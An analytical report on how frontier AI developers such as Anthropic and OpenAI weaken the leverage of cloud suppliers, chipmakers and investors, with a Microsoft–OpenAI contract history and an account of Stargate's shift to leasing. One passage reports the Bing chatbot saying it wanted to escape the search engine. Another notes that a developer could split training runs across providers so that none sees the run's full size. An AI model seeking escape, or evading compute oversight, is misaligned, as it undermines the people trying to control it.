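# How frontier AI developers reduce their dependence on outside suppliers and investors, and what leverage remains

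## Why outside suppliers and investors could hold power over AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Training a model and running it for users, which is called inference, both require compute, the processing capacity of data centers filled with specialized chips. Few developers own all the compute they use. Developers rent it from cloud companies, buy or lease chips, and raise money by borrowing and selling shares.

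Some proposals for governing AI rely on developers' dependence on outside suppliers and investors. A cloud company, chip seller, lender or investor that can withhold something a developer needs could demand that the developer meet certain safety standards as a condition of continued supply or funding. This power, called third-party leverage, needs no new law, but it lasts only as long as the developer cannot easily get the same thing elsewhere. Developers have been building data centers, designing chips, spreading their purchases over more suppliers and raising money in the Gulf. How much leverage remains depends on what each supplier provides and how long it would take to replace.

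### What a developer buys

The central input is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. The chip's designer usually pays a foundry, above all TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture it. The chips then need a data center with cooling, fast network links and so much electricity that the industry often measures compute in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. OpenAI had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. OpenAI rents this capacity, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as of 2026.

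A few companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. With so few sellers, compute could be a chokepoint, where a developer could not quickly work around a supplier's refusal.

Compute also makes up most of developers' spending. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for inference. Together, these made up about 70 percent of the total. Compute's share was around 60 percent at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai for the parts of 2025 that their filings cover. In the second quarter of 2026, compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend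 up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

AI developers pay for compute with debt and equity, which often come from the companies that sell it. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) traced these ties through the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion, offered up to $15 billion more, and still holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and also finances the rent.

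The cloud companies are also a sales channel. Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales, as McEachran noted in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). If a cloud company ended its partnership with Anthropic, Anthropic could lose customers as well as computers.

### Cloud companies as enforcers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out what cloud companies could do with this position. They began from precedent. Governments already require airlines to check passengers' identities and deny boarding in some cases, and require banks to keep records and stop illicit transfers. A compute provider, their term for any firm that makes computing resources available for AI, could stand between regulator and developer in the same way. They gave it four roles:

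- **Securer.** The provider protects its buildings, hardware and networks, for example to keep thieves from copying a customer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- **Record keeper.** It retains data on who used how much compute. After an incident, investigators could use the records to trace a harmful system to its developer.
- **Verifier.** It checks what customers report. If a developer claims to have trained several small models, and one large model would have triggered a reporting duty, the provider can compare the claim with the use of its hardware.
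- **Enforcer.** It restricts compute, for example by withholding capacity for a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

Compute providers are better equipped for some of these roles than for others. They can easily close an account, and already do. They can probably also use billing and hardware data to distinguish large-scale training from inference and estimate the compute involved. But Heim and colleagues found that a provider could not confirm finer details, such as whether a developer had run a particular safety evaluation, without seeing the customer's code or data. They hoped that confidential computing, which lets a customer prove one fact about a workload while hiding the rest, would eventually make this possible. With the tools available in 2024, a supplier could therefore enforce a limit on the size of training runs far more easily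 than a promise to test models before release.

Most of the paper's enforcement examples also presuppose a government rule. Its American case study was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order gave providers no general duty to halt dangerous training, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The paper describes a private route too, in which providers could write safety requirements into their terms of service and cut off customers that break them. Only this route is third-party leverage in the strict sense, because it depends on the supplier's own decision to refuse service.

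A developer that owns its data centers has no outside provider that could refuse it service. Heim and colleagues address this problem by including companies that use their own compute internally in their scheme, so that a firm cannot escape by labeling its use "internal provisions" or by declining to call itself a customer. They also discuss cases where the provider and developer are the same firm, as at Google, or close partners, as with Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic. Both sides profit from rapid progress in such cases, and Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting." Their proposed remedies include outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection, licensing rules that secure the provider's independence, and antitrust limits on the partnerships.

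In a list of unsolved problems, they wrote that in-house compute may weaken verification and enforcement, and suggested that regulators might have to inspect the data centers directly. They compared this to corporations running their own banks.

Nearly all of these remedies need a public authority. The scheme can cover a developer that owns its compute if the law covers such developers. Private enforcement through terms of service cannot reach them, since a company has little reason to cut off its own compute.

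Other writers focus on those who provide money. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) includes asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) among the parties it calls on to act, because these investors have trillions of dollars of exposure to frontier AI. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that common standards and disclosure rules would turn technical risks into financial ones that insurers, investors and buyers could price.

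Investors have less leverage than the size of their investments suggests, because they cannot withhold money they have already paid. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand, so one investor's refusal to provide more would do it little immediate harm. Anthropic's investors cannot easily use votes instead. Under the structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters once the company goes public, a trust generally elects most of the board, and the non-voting stock belongs mainly to strategic business partners.

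Investors have more room to set conditions on future installments, though the conditions that Zinner lists reward growth. Google's further $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon will pay its $15 billion in steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity.

### A test of leverage

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, supplied the theory behind these proposals. He argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties, so it makes no sense to call someone powerful without saying over whom. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when it is more invested in goals that A can help it reach, and less when it can reach those goals elsewhere, allowing for what it would have to give up to do so. In one of his examples, a home builder who needs a loan depends on a lender more if he badly wants the house, and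 less if other lenders have capital.

Emerson defined one party's power over another as the amount of resistance it could overcome in the other. A party can have power without using it, so a supplier that never made a safety demand may still have been able to enforce one.

His two variables translate into a simple sum. Let C be the total cost to the developer of meeting a condition, L the income it would lose each month without the supplier, and T the number of months it would need to find a replacement. The developer does better to comply only if

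C < L × T

Here L is how much the developer needs the input, T is how hard the input is to get elsewhere, and C is the resistance the supplier has to overcome.

Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month from services running on one supplier's machines. The supplier demands a safety measure that would cost the developer $3 billion, perhaps by delaying a product. If replacing the supplier would take six months, losing it would cost $6 billion, and the developer should accept the condition. If the developer has alternatives ready and needs only two months, the loss would be $2 billion, and it should refuse. The supplier's size and its condition are the same in both cases, so the difference in its leverage comes from how long it would take to replace.

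Notice periods also reduce a supplier's leverage. Suppose replacement takes six months, but the contract requires the supplier to give three months' notice. The developer can start looking for a replacement immediately, so it goes without capacity for three months and loses $3 billion. Accepting the supplier's condition would cost the same amount, so the supplier has lost its advantage.

The threat must also be one that the supplier would carry out. Let G be the supplier's gain from enforcing the condition, R its monthly revenue from the developer, and M the months it would need to find another customer for the capacity. A threat is credible only if

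G > R × M

Suppose the developer pays $400 million a month and the supplier values enforcement at $500 million, because it fears lawsuits or damage to its reputation if the developer's model causes harm. If the capacity would sit idle for three months, cutting the developer off would cost the supplier $1.2 billion. The developer can then ignore the threat, even though it would lose $6 billion if the supplier carried it out. If another customer would take the machines within a month, the supplier would lose at most $400 million, which is less than the value it places on enforcement, so the threat is credible.

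A general shortage of compute therefore strengthens the supplier, because the developer takes longer to find new capacity and the supplier finds a new customer sooner. There may be many such customers, since Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. A glut would have the opposite effects and weaken the supplier.

For safety conditions, the second inequality is harder to satisfy because the supplier alone risks losing revenue, while most of the benefit of safer AI goes to others. Suppliers would have a financial reason to enforce these conditions if they had a legal duty to do so and risked a fine for failing, or if their insurance cost more when they supplied careless developers. Without such incentives, a supplier may have great power over a developer but no reason to use it for safety.

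The test is crude. It overstates the developer's loss by ignoring the fees the developer stops paying when it loses a supplier. Deducting those fees reduces the six-month loss in the example from $6 billion to $3.6 billion, which is still above the cost of the condition. The test also understates the loss by leaving out customers who never return and the advantage rivals gain while a training run is stopped. Finally, it treats the demand as a single event. Emerson expected that when one party used a power advantage, the weaker party would try to escape it, so a supplier that enforces a condition today may have less leverage at the next negotiation.

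### How developers can weaken it

Pfeffer and Salancik applied Emerson's account to companies in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the main statement of resource dependence theory. They argue that managers want their organization to survive and keep its autonomy, and manage its suppliers accordingly. In *Resource Dependence Theory*, Davis and Cobb (2009) rank the available tactics by how much each constrains the organization. Finding alternative suppliers constrains it least, followed by alliances, joint ventures and minority investments, then board seats for the parties it depends on, and finally merger. Most of the moves open to an AI developer fit on this scale, and each changes a term in the test.

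A second supplier shortens T, but only if it has spare capacity and the developer's programs already run on its chips. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and its own software assigns work among them. Forlini reports that this software took years of investment to build and reduces dependence on any one supplier.

Splitting a training run among several providers can also hide its full size from each of them. Heim and colleagues worried about this and calculated that a developer would need more than ten providers to keep a next-generation model under a well-chosen compute threshold. But a developer may need only one ready alternative to escape a condition set by a private supplier.

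A developer can go further through vertical integration, which means taking over a stage of production whose output it used to buy. Pfeffer and Salancik described this as "a method of extending organizational control over exchanges vital to its operation." A developer with its own data center no longer depends on a cloud company, but it still needs chips, electricity and usually a lender, so it depends more directly on suppliers further up the supply chain, where there may be fewer sellers. Integration can also be partial. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as essentially setting up its own data centers, Anthropic's partners will provide the sites and power and manage the facilities, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment for $125.2 billion over five years. This reduces Anthropic's reliance on cloud companies that compete with it, but makes it reliant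 on landlords and equipment lessors.

A developer may build its own capacity for reasons other than independence. Anthropic also expects its program to save money in the long run, and a developer may build because it cannot rent enough. Davis and Cobb report that early studies found mergers between industries to be more common where the industries traded with each other, as Pfeffer and Salancik's theory predicted, but correlations among whole industries are weak evidence of why a particular firm acts. American companies later turned to outsourcing on a large scale, so the preferred tactic for managing dependence can change within a few decades.

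Long contracts can limit a supplier's freedom to refuse service. A supplier with no contractual right to stop for safety reasons would have to break the contract and pay damages, which makes a threat to stop more expensive to carry out. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036, and it can leave only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it, according to Zinner. These terms bind Anthropic, and they protect it from a refusal only to the extent that the supplier has also given up its right to leave or wants to keep the guaranteed income.

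Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are much easier to end. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the capacity under these agreements could disappear before its replacement arrives. T is long in that situation.

A developer can also make the supplier depend on it. Davis and Cobb give the textbook case of General Motors and Fisher Body. GM could not readily get car bodies in volume elsewhere, and Fisher had no other buyer of comparable size. An AI supplier may depend on a developer for revenue, for the value of its shares in the developer, or for models that it uses in its own products. Anthropic's agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99 percent, though Google can waive the cap. If Google held that stake and Anthropic were valued at $1.5 trillion, the low end of McEachran's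 range for the public offering, every 1 percent fall in Anthropic's value would cost Google about $2.2 billion. An interruption of service large enough to make Anthropic give in would probably lower its share price by more than 1 percent. Emerson cautioned, however, that power does not disappear when it is balanced. Two companies that depend heavily on each other can both exert strong control, and each has good reason to avoid an open break.

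Emerson also noted that the weaker party can reduce its dependence by wanting the goods less. A developer that could train competitive models on much less compute would shrink L. Nothing suggests that Anthropic plans to do this; it told investors that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute."

The T in the test is the time a developer needs to find a supplier that does not impose the same condition, so five cloud companies with identical safety terms would give it no more room than one. A single newcomer without those terms, such as a foreign fund interested only in returns or a chipmaker outside the reach of American rules, could weaken the leverage of all five. Suppliers could respond by acting together, much as Emerson described weaker parties forming coalitions to deny a stronger one its alternatives, but competitors that agree on whom to refuse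 risk violating antitrust law. Public rules have a similar weakness. Heim and colleagues warned that a country that regulates compute on its own gives providers and their customers a reason to move to a more lenient one.

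## OpenAI and Microsoft: how an exclusive cloud supplier lost its hold

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Under the partnership, OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, exclusively. The companies announced three revisions to the partnership between January 2025 and April 2026, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in stages.

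### Exclusive supply from 2019

Exclusivity gave Microsoft more leverage than its machines alone would have. When an ordinary cloud company refuses service, the developer has to find other machines. If Microsoft had refused service, OpenAI would also have had to get out of its contract, either by persuading Microsoft to release it or by arguing that the refusal had already released it. That would have lengthened T, the time OpenAI needed to replace its supplier.

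The 2019 deal also let Microsoft veto a merger that OpenAI might pursue for safety reasons. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, wanted OpenAI to commit to a "merge and assist" clause. If a rival came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI would stop competing and donate its resources to that rival. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. Tech Brew, summarizing an investigation by The New Yorker, reported that the clause was Amodei's top safety demand during the negotiations. He learned of Microsoft's veto as the deal closed. Microsoft had a commercial reason to want it, since a merger could have given a competitor the research Microsoft had paid for.

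### A right of first refusal, January 2025

Microsoft (2025) announced the first revision in *Microsoft and OpenAI evolve partnership to drive the next phase of AI*, which accompanied the launch of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program with Oracle and other partners. OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure, and Microsoft gave up its exclusivity over new capacity in return for a right of first refusal. Microsoft also wrote that it had "approved" OpenAI's plan to build additional capacity, primarily for research and training, so presumably OpenAI needed its approval and Microsoft could have refused.

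Microsoft may have had little to gain by refusing to let OpenAI use other cloud suppliers. OpenAI's compute grew an estimated tenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, and a supplier that cannot or does not want to build that fast loses less by allowing competitors to supply some of the capacity.

A right of first refusal normally lets its holder take a deal before anyone else can, but if the holder declines, the other side may take the deal elsewhere. Microsoft could therefore keep a new OpenAI contract from Oracle or Google by agreeing to supply the capacity itself, but it could not stop OpenAI from getting the capacity. If Microsoft had declined to supply a new training cluster because it thought the planned model was dangerous, OpenAI could have rented one from another company. This makes a right of first refusal much weaker than exclusivity for a supplier that wants to impose a safety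 condition.

Microsoft loosened its control over where OpenAI trained its models before it loosened its control over how OpenAI sold access to them. Under the January terms, OpenAI could train models outside Microsoft's cloud, Azure, but still had to use Azure to run its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Heim and colleagues' example of enforcement, in which a cloud company withholds capacity for a very large training run, depends on the control over training that Microsoft gave up first.

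### The October 2025 restructuring

Microsoft (2025) described the second revision in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, which OpenAI (2025) also published on its own site. OpenAI was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft supported the change and held about 27 percent of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, it would have held 32.5 percent.

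OpenAI also contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, so it was no longer entitled to take OpenAI's orders for new computing capacity by matching other suppliers' offers. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products now runs to 2032 instead of 2030.

Microsoft kept more control over sales. The API stayed on Azure, except for American national security customers, while OpenAI could put its other products on any cloud. OpenAI also gained the right to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the models met certain capability criteria. A power to block such releases could have mattered for safety, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. The companies did not explain whether the criteria were meant to protect the public or Microsoft's sales.

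Two of the October terms resemble safety conditions, but both appear to restrict Microsoft, and neither sets a standard that OpenAI must meet to keep its compute. The first extends Microsoft's license to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails." The second applies if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared it. The resulting models are then subject to compute thresholds, set well above the scale of the systems used to train the leading models of 2025.

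The agreement also introduced a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Previously, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and a declaration might have ended or changed Microsoft's rights. Fortune reported that Microsoft was said to worry that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. The panel therefore removed a threat that OpenAI had held over its supplier.

The panel's verdict would help decide when Microsoft's rights ended. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, its exclusive hosting of the API and its share of OpenAI's revenue would all last until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. But the companies gave the panel no say over training or release, so it could not have delayed the launch of a system that it had confirmed was as capable as a person.

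### What Microsoft kept after April 2026

The third revision made most of the panel's work unnecessary. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI did not mention the panel, which may still determine when Microsoft's access to research methods ends.

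OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud company. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's AWS and Google Cloud, so the change partly confirmed existing practice. Oracle and CoreWeave had also become main suppliers of its compute alongside Microsoft. Microsoft's loss of exclusivity allowed OpenAI to use more suppliers, but OpenAI's demand for compute was probably the stronger cause, because Microsoft let other suppliers in while also selling OpenAI more of its own capacity.

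Microsoft may still have some power to block OpenAI's launches. OpenAI's products must ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities." Foley takes this to mean that Microsoft is unable or unwilling, so a refusal would again free OpenAI to launch elsewhere. Read literally, the exception applies only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling. On that reading, if Microsoft could host a model but objected to its safety, it might be able to delay the launch, though it would be relying on an awkwardly worded clause about product timing.

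Microsoft can also threaten to stop supplying the Azure capacity that OpenAI already uses. OpenAI could not replace a large block of compute within weeks. The announcements mention neither a notice period nor a right to suspend service over safety, so it is unclear how quickly Microsoft could lawfully act. OpenAI could move its paying customers to machines from its other suppliers and postpone research, which would reduce L, the income it lost each month.

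Carrying out the threat would be expensive for Microsoft. The companies published no schedule for the $250 billion, but if OpenAI spent it evenly over six years, Microsoft would receive about $3.5 billion a month. Three months of idle machines would cost Microsoft more than $10 billion. If the dispute also took 5 percent off OpenAI's value, Microsoft's stake would lose almost $7 billion at the October 2025 valuation. The threat would be credible only if Microsoft valued the safety condition at more than $17 billion. During a shortage, Microsoft could rent the machines to someone else sooner and avoid most of the lost revenue, but it would still bear the loss on its stake.

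The stake and the revenue share therefore give Microsoft reasons not to refuse. The companies did not describe a shareholder's right to stop a training run or a release in any of the three announcements. The revenue share gives Microsoft a reason to want OpenAI's products on sale early, but the cap weakens that reason. If OpenAI will reach the cap before 2030 anyway, a delay changes only when Microsoft receives the money.

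### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft could once influence model releases without cutting off computing power. Its response to the British government ahead of the 2023 AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023) described a joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board, whose processes dated from 2021. A model that crossed a capability threshold the companies had agreed on would go to the board before its first release or before either company built it into a product. Teams from the companies documented how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft wrote that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this review. Microsoft then separately reviewed each product that used a model.

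Such a board gives a supplier leverage that it can use without losing revenue. The supplier needs much less reason to ask for another month of testing than to suspend service. But Microsoft's description of the board covered what triggered a review and what paperwork the review required. It included no voting rule and no statement that the board could stop a release.

Later accounts suggest that staff at least regarded the review as compulsory. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave a deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She testified that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, and that this was incorrect. Clearance would have been unnecessary if the review were optional.

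Microsoft caused the best-documented failure of the joint board. In 2022 it tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing, months before the model's public release. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes a New Yorker investigation, which found that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave a similar account in testimony in the Musk case. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model did not pose a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful."

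In February 2023, after users reported disturbing conversations with the new Bing chatbot, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models." The statement did not mention GPT-4, but it does not rule out a later test with that model. The jury in the Musk case found for OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the case concerned whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle what happened in India. Sworn testimony and an investigation based on internal documents agree that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 there before the board had reviewed it, so the main facts are fairly secure. It is unknown whether the board would have approved the test if Microsoft had asked.

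It is also unclear what became of the board. None of the companies' three partnership announcements mentioned it. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) explains how the company decides on releases, but describes only reviews by its own experts, who received more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the post that introduced the report, says these reviews covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft can therefore still decline to sell a model it considers unsafe. Before April 2026, that would have kept the model's API off the market for most customers, but OpenAI could now offer the same model through Amazon or Google.

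### Did Microsoft lose a veto it would have used?

On paper, Microsoft lost a great deal of leverage over OpenAI. Until January 2025 it was the exclusive supplier of the cloud computing OpenAI depended on, and it had helped to set up a safety review years before any law required one. If Microsoft had come to think that OpenAI was about to train something dangerous, it could have refused to supply the capacity, and OpenAI could not have replaced it quickly. Microsoft could also have used its influence in private, because there would be little public evidence if the review board had asked for more tests and got them.

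In the known disputes over safety, by contrast, OpenAI urged caution and Microsoft pressed ahead. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing, because reducing its inaccurate and strange responses might take time. Microsoft launched anyway, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. The chatbot soon told a New York Times columnist that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him (Fortune, 2023). The same month, Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's vice president for consumer marketing, defended public testing by saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

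Microsoft was OpenAI's supplier, but it was also a major customer that needed OpenAI's models to sell competitive products. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, produced its answers with models from the Azure OpenAI Service, and Copilot's voice feature ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Microsoft's own products would have suffered if it had stopped OpenAI from training or releasing models.

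Microsoft has since worked to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. It developed the Phi family of small language models, which are cheaper to run but cannot replace OpenAI's largest systems. The October 2025 agreement freed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), issued in February, Microsoft tests its own most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and promises to pause development if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. The framework also applies to other companies' models if Microsoft has trained them further with more than a third of the compute used to train the original, so an OpenAI model that Microsoft resells with light changes would not qualify.

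With its own models, Microsoft would lose less by refusing to serve OpenAI, which makes a threat to do so more credible. But the two companies would also be direct competitors, so OpenAI could argue that a safety condition on its service was a pretext for holding back a rival, and a court or antitrust agency might agree.

The contract revisions are better evidence of Microsoft's priorities than its general statements about responsible AI. Each time, Microsoft had something OpenAI wanted. The published terms show that Microsoft obtained Azure purchases, shares, longer access to OpenAI's technology and a revenue share that no longer depends on AGI. None of those terms makes supply conditional on OpenAI meeting a safety requirement. Confidential terms might, but Microsoft would have had good reason to publicize such a commitment.

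In the 2023 response in which it described the joint board, Microsoft also backed an internationally coordinated safety licensing system for highly capable models. This is compatible with its reluctance to act alone, since licensing would bind its competitors too.

The public record therefore suggests that Microsoft could have imposed a safety condition but had no commercial reason to do so. The loss of that power still matters, because a serious accident or a law making suppliers liable for their customers' models could have given Microsoft a reason. In 2024 Microsoft alone might have been able to halt a training run at OpenAI by refusing to supply computing power, but by 2026 Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google would have had to refuse as well.

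## Stargate: from owning data centers to leasing them

In January 2025, OpenAI and three partners announced Stargate, a company that would build data centers for OpenAI across the United States. On the same day, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. Stargate could have made OpenAI a part-owner of the sites where it trains its models, but by the spring of 2026 OpenAI had turned to renting capacity instead. Lenders' doubts that OpenAI could repay them seem to have contributed to the change.

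### The plan of January 2025

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX, and Oracle, a business software company that also rents out computing power. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, was to be chairman. Oracle, Nvidia and OpenAI would build and operate the computing system, with Microsoft and the chip designer Arm as further technology partners.

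Under this plan, OpenAI would have owned part of the company that held the data centers, alongside other shareholders including SoftBank, its main financier, and one of its suppliers. SoftBank could still have withheld money for the next site. But as a shareholder in charge of operations, OpenAI would have had a say in who could interrupt work at the sites already running, which a tenant has only if its contract provides it.

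By September 2025, most of the planned capacity depended on a separate contract between OpenAI and Oracle. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters* that the partners had chosen five more sites, bringing their plans to nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion over three years. SoftBank would develop two of the sites, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio. Oracle would develop the other three under an expanded version of a July 2025 deal for up to 4.5 GW, worth more than $300 billion over five years.

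### The companies behind the Abilene campus

The first Stargate campus is in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI says in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it trained GPT-5.5 there. Oracle said in November 2026 that a later OpenAI model, which it called Astra-6, was also trained there. Anyone able to shut down the campus could therefore have interrupted work on two of OpenAI's leading models.

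At least seven companies have had a part in the campus. Crusoe, a data center developer, builds it. In 2024 Crusoe formed a joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure to own the buildings, and JPMorgan Chase lent much of the construction money. Oracle rents the buildings on a long lease and runs its cloud service there on Nvidia's GB200 systems. OpenAI uses the campus by buying computing power from Oracle.

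OpenAI pays Oracle out of its sales and money from investors, Oracle pays rent to the owners of the buildings, and the owners repay their lenders. Each company mainly has contracts with those it pays or is paid by, which limits whom it can threaten.

Oracle could cut off OpenAI's access fastest because it operates the cloud service. It could technically do so within hours, whatever its contract allows. The owners of the buildings lease them to Oracle, so they would have to act against Oracle to reach OpenAI. A construction lender is one step further away. It can normally demand early repayment only if the borrower misses a payment or breaks another term of the loan, and taking over a building can take months. A lender that did take over a data center would usually want the tenant to stay and keep paying rent. Nvidia cannot easily take back systems it has sold, but it could refuse to supply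 the next generation.

By leasing the campus instead of being its sole owner, OpenAI took on a supplier that could lock it out of the machines.

### Why OpenAI turned to leasing

Cost was a problem from early on. At the Abilene event in September 2025, Sam Altman said that chips made up "a humongous percentage of the capex," meaning the up-front spending on a data center. OpenAI earns revenue over the many months that customers use the chips, so it struggles to pay for them in advance. Nvidia had just signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion, and Goldman reported that Altman thought the deal would let OpenAI spread the cost over time, much as a cloud customer does.

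The partners also argued for months over who would have ultimate control of the planned sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, which summarizes a Financial Times investigation. SoftBank eventually agreed to own and develop a data center in Texas, while OpenAI would design and operate it on a long-term lease. This was probably the Milam County site, since Oracle already had Abilene.

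Lenders were another obstacle. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*, OpenAI had to give up building its own sites because lenders refused to finance huge construction costs for a company that had never made a profit. The article draws on a report by The Information, which cited two people familiar with the changes. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of industrial compute, partly confirmed the lenders' role on the record, saying they feared a boom and bust and were "very conservative on how they want to invest, and understandably so."

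Landlords had similar doubts. The British developer Nscale had planned to lease a site in Narvik, Norway, to OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft took over the lease and will rent computing power there to OpenAI. One person involved in the projects preferred Microsoft as a tenant because it was more creditworthy. OpenAI's weaker credit therefore made it more dependent in Norway on Microsoft, whose exclusive rights it had spent a year negotiating away.

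OpenAI also put a British data center project on hold, citing regulation and energy costs. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, replied that only OpenAI's "financing environment" had changed since it committed to the project. Narayan had a political reason to deny that British rules were to blame, but his explanation fits what happened in Norway and the United States.

OpenAI's account is quite different. In April 2026 it wrote that its strategy "has not changed" and that it had always meant to work with partners, because no single company could build so much alone. It conceded that "financing models and partnership structures may evolve," and put more weight on getting capacity quickly and keeping its options open. It had promised to secure 10 GW in the United States by 2029 and had already passed that figure, with more than 3 GW added in the previous 90 days. "Secured" presumably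 includes sites still under construction, because OpenAI had less than 2 GW running at the end of 2025.

The two accounts agree on much of what happened. OpenAI told the Financial Times that Stargate was an "umbrella for our compute strategy," a term broad enough to include rented capacity. A person involved in the project said that OpenAI had "sidelined first-party data centres," meaning its own. The accounts differ over whether OpenAI chose to lease or had to lease.

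Katti gave a practical reason for leasing, saying that data centers take about three years to build while OpenAI's needs change every three months. A company in that position might rent even if banks were eager to lend to it. When OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, he similarly said that it had decided to put the capacity in other locations and had more than half a dozen sites under development. But flexibility does not explain why landlords preferred Microsoft or why the original plan included ownership. Lenders' reluctance probably narrowed OpenAI's choices, and its need for speed made leasing easier to accept.

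OpenAI also reduced its spending plans. The Deep Dive compares an earlier pledge of $1.4 trillion by 2033 with a projection of about $600 billion through 2030. The new total is 57 percent lower, but this overstates the cut in annual spending because the new plan covers three fewer years. Spread evenly from the start of 2026, the old plan comes to $175 billion a year and the new one to $120 billion, a cut of about 31 percent. If OpenAI had meant to spend most of the $1.4 trillion in the later years, the cut before 2031 would be even smaller.

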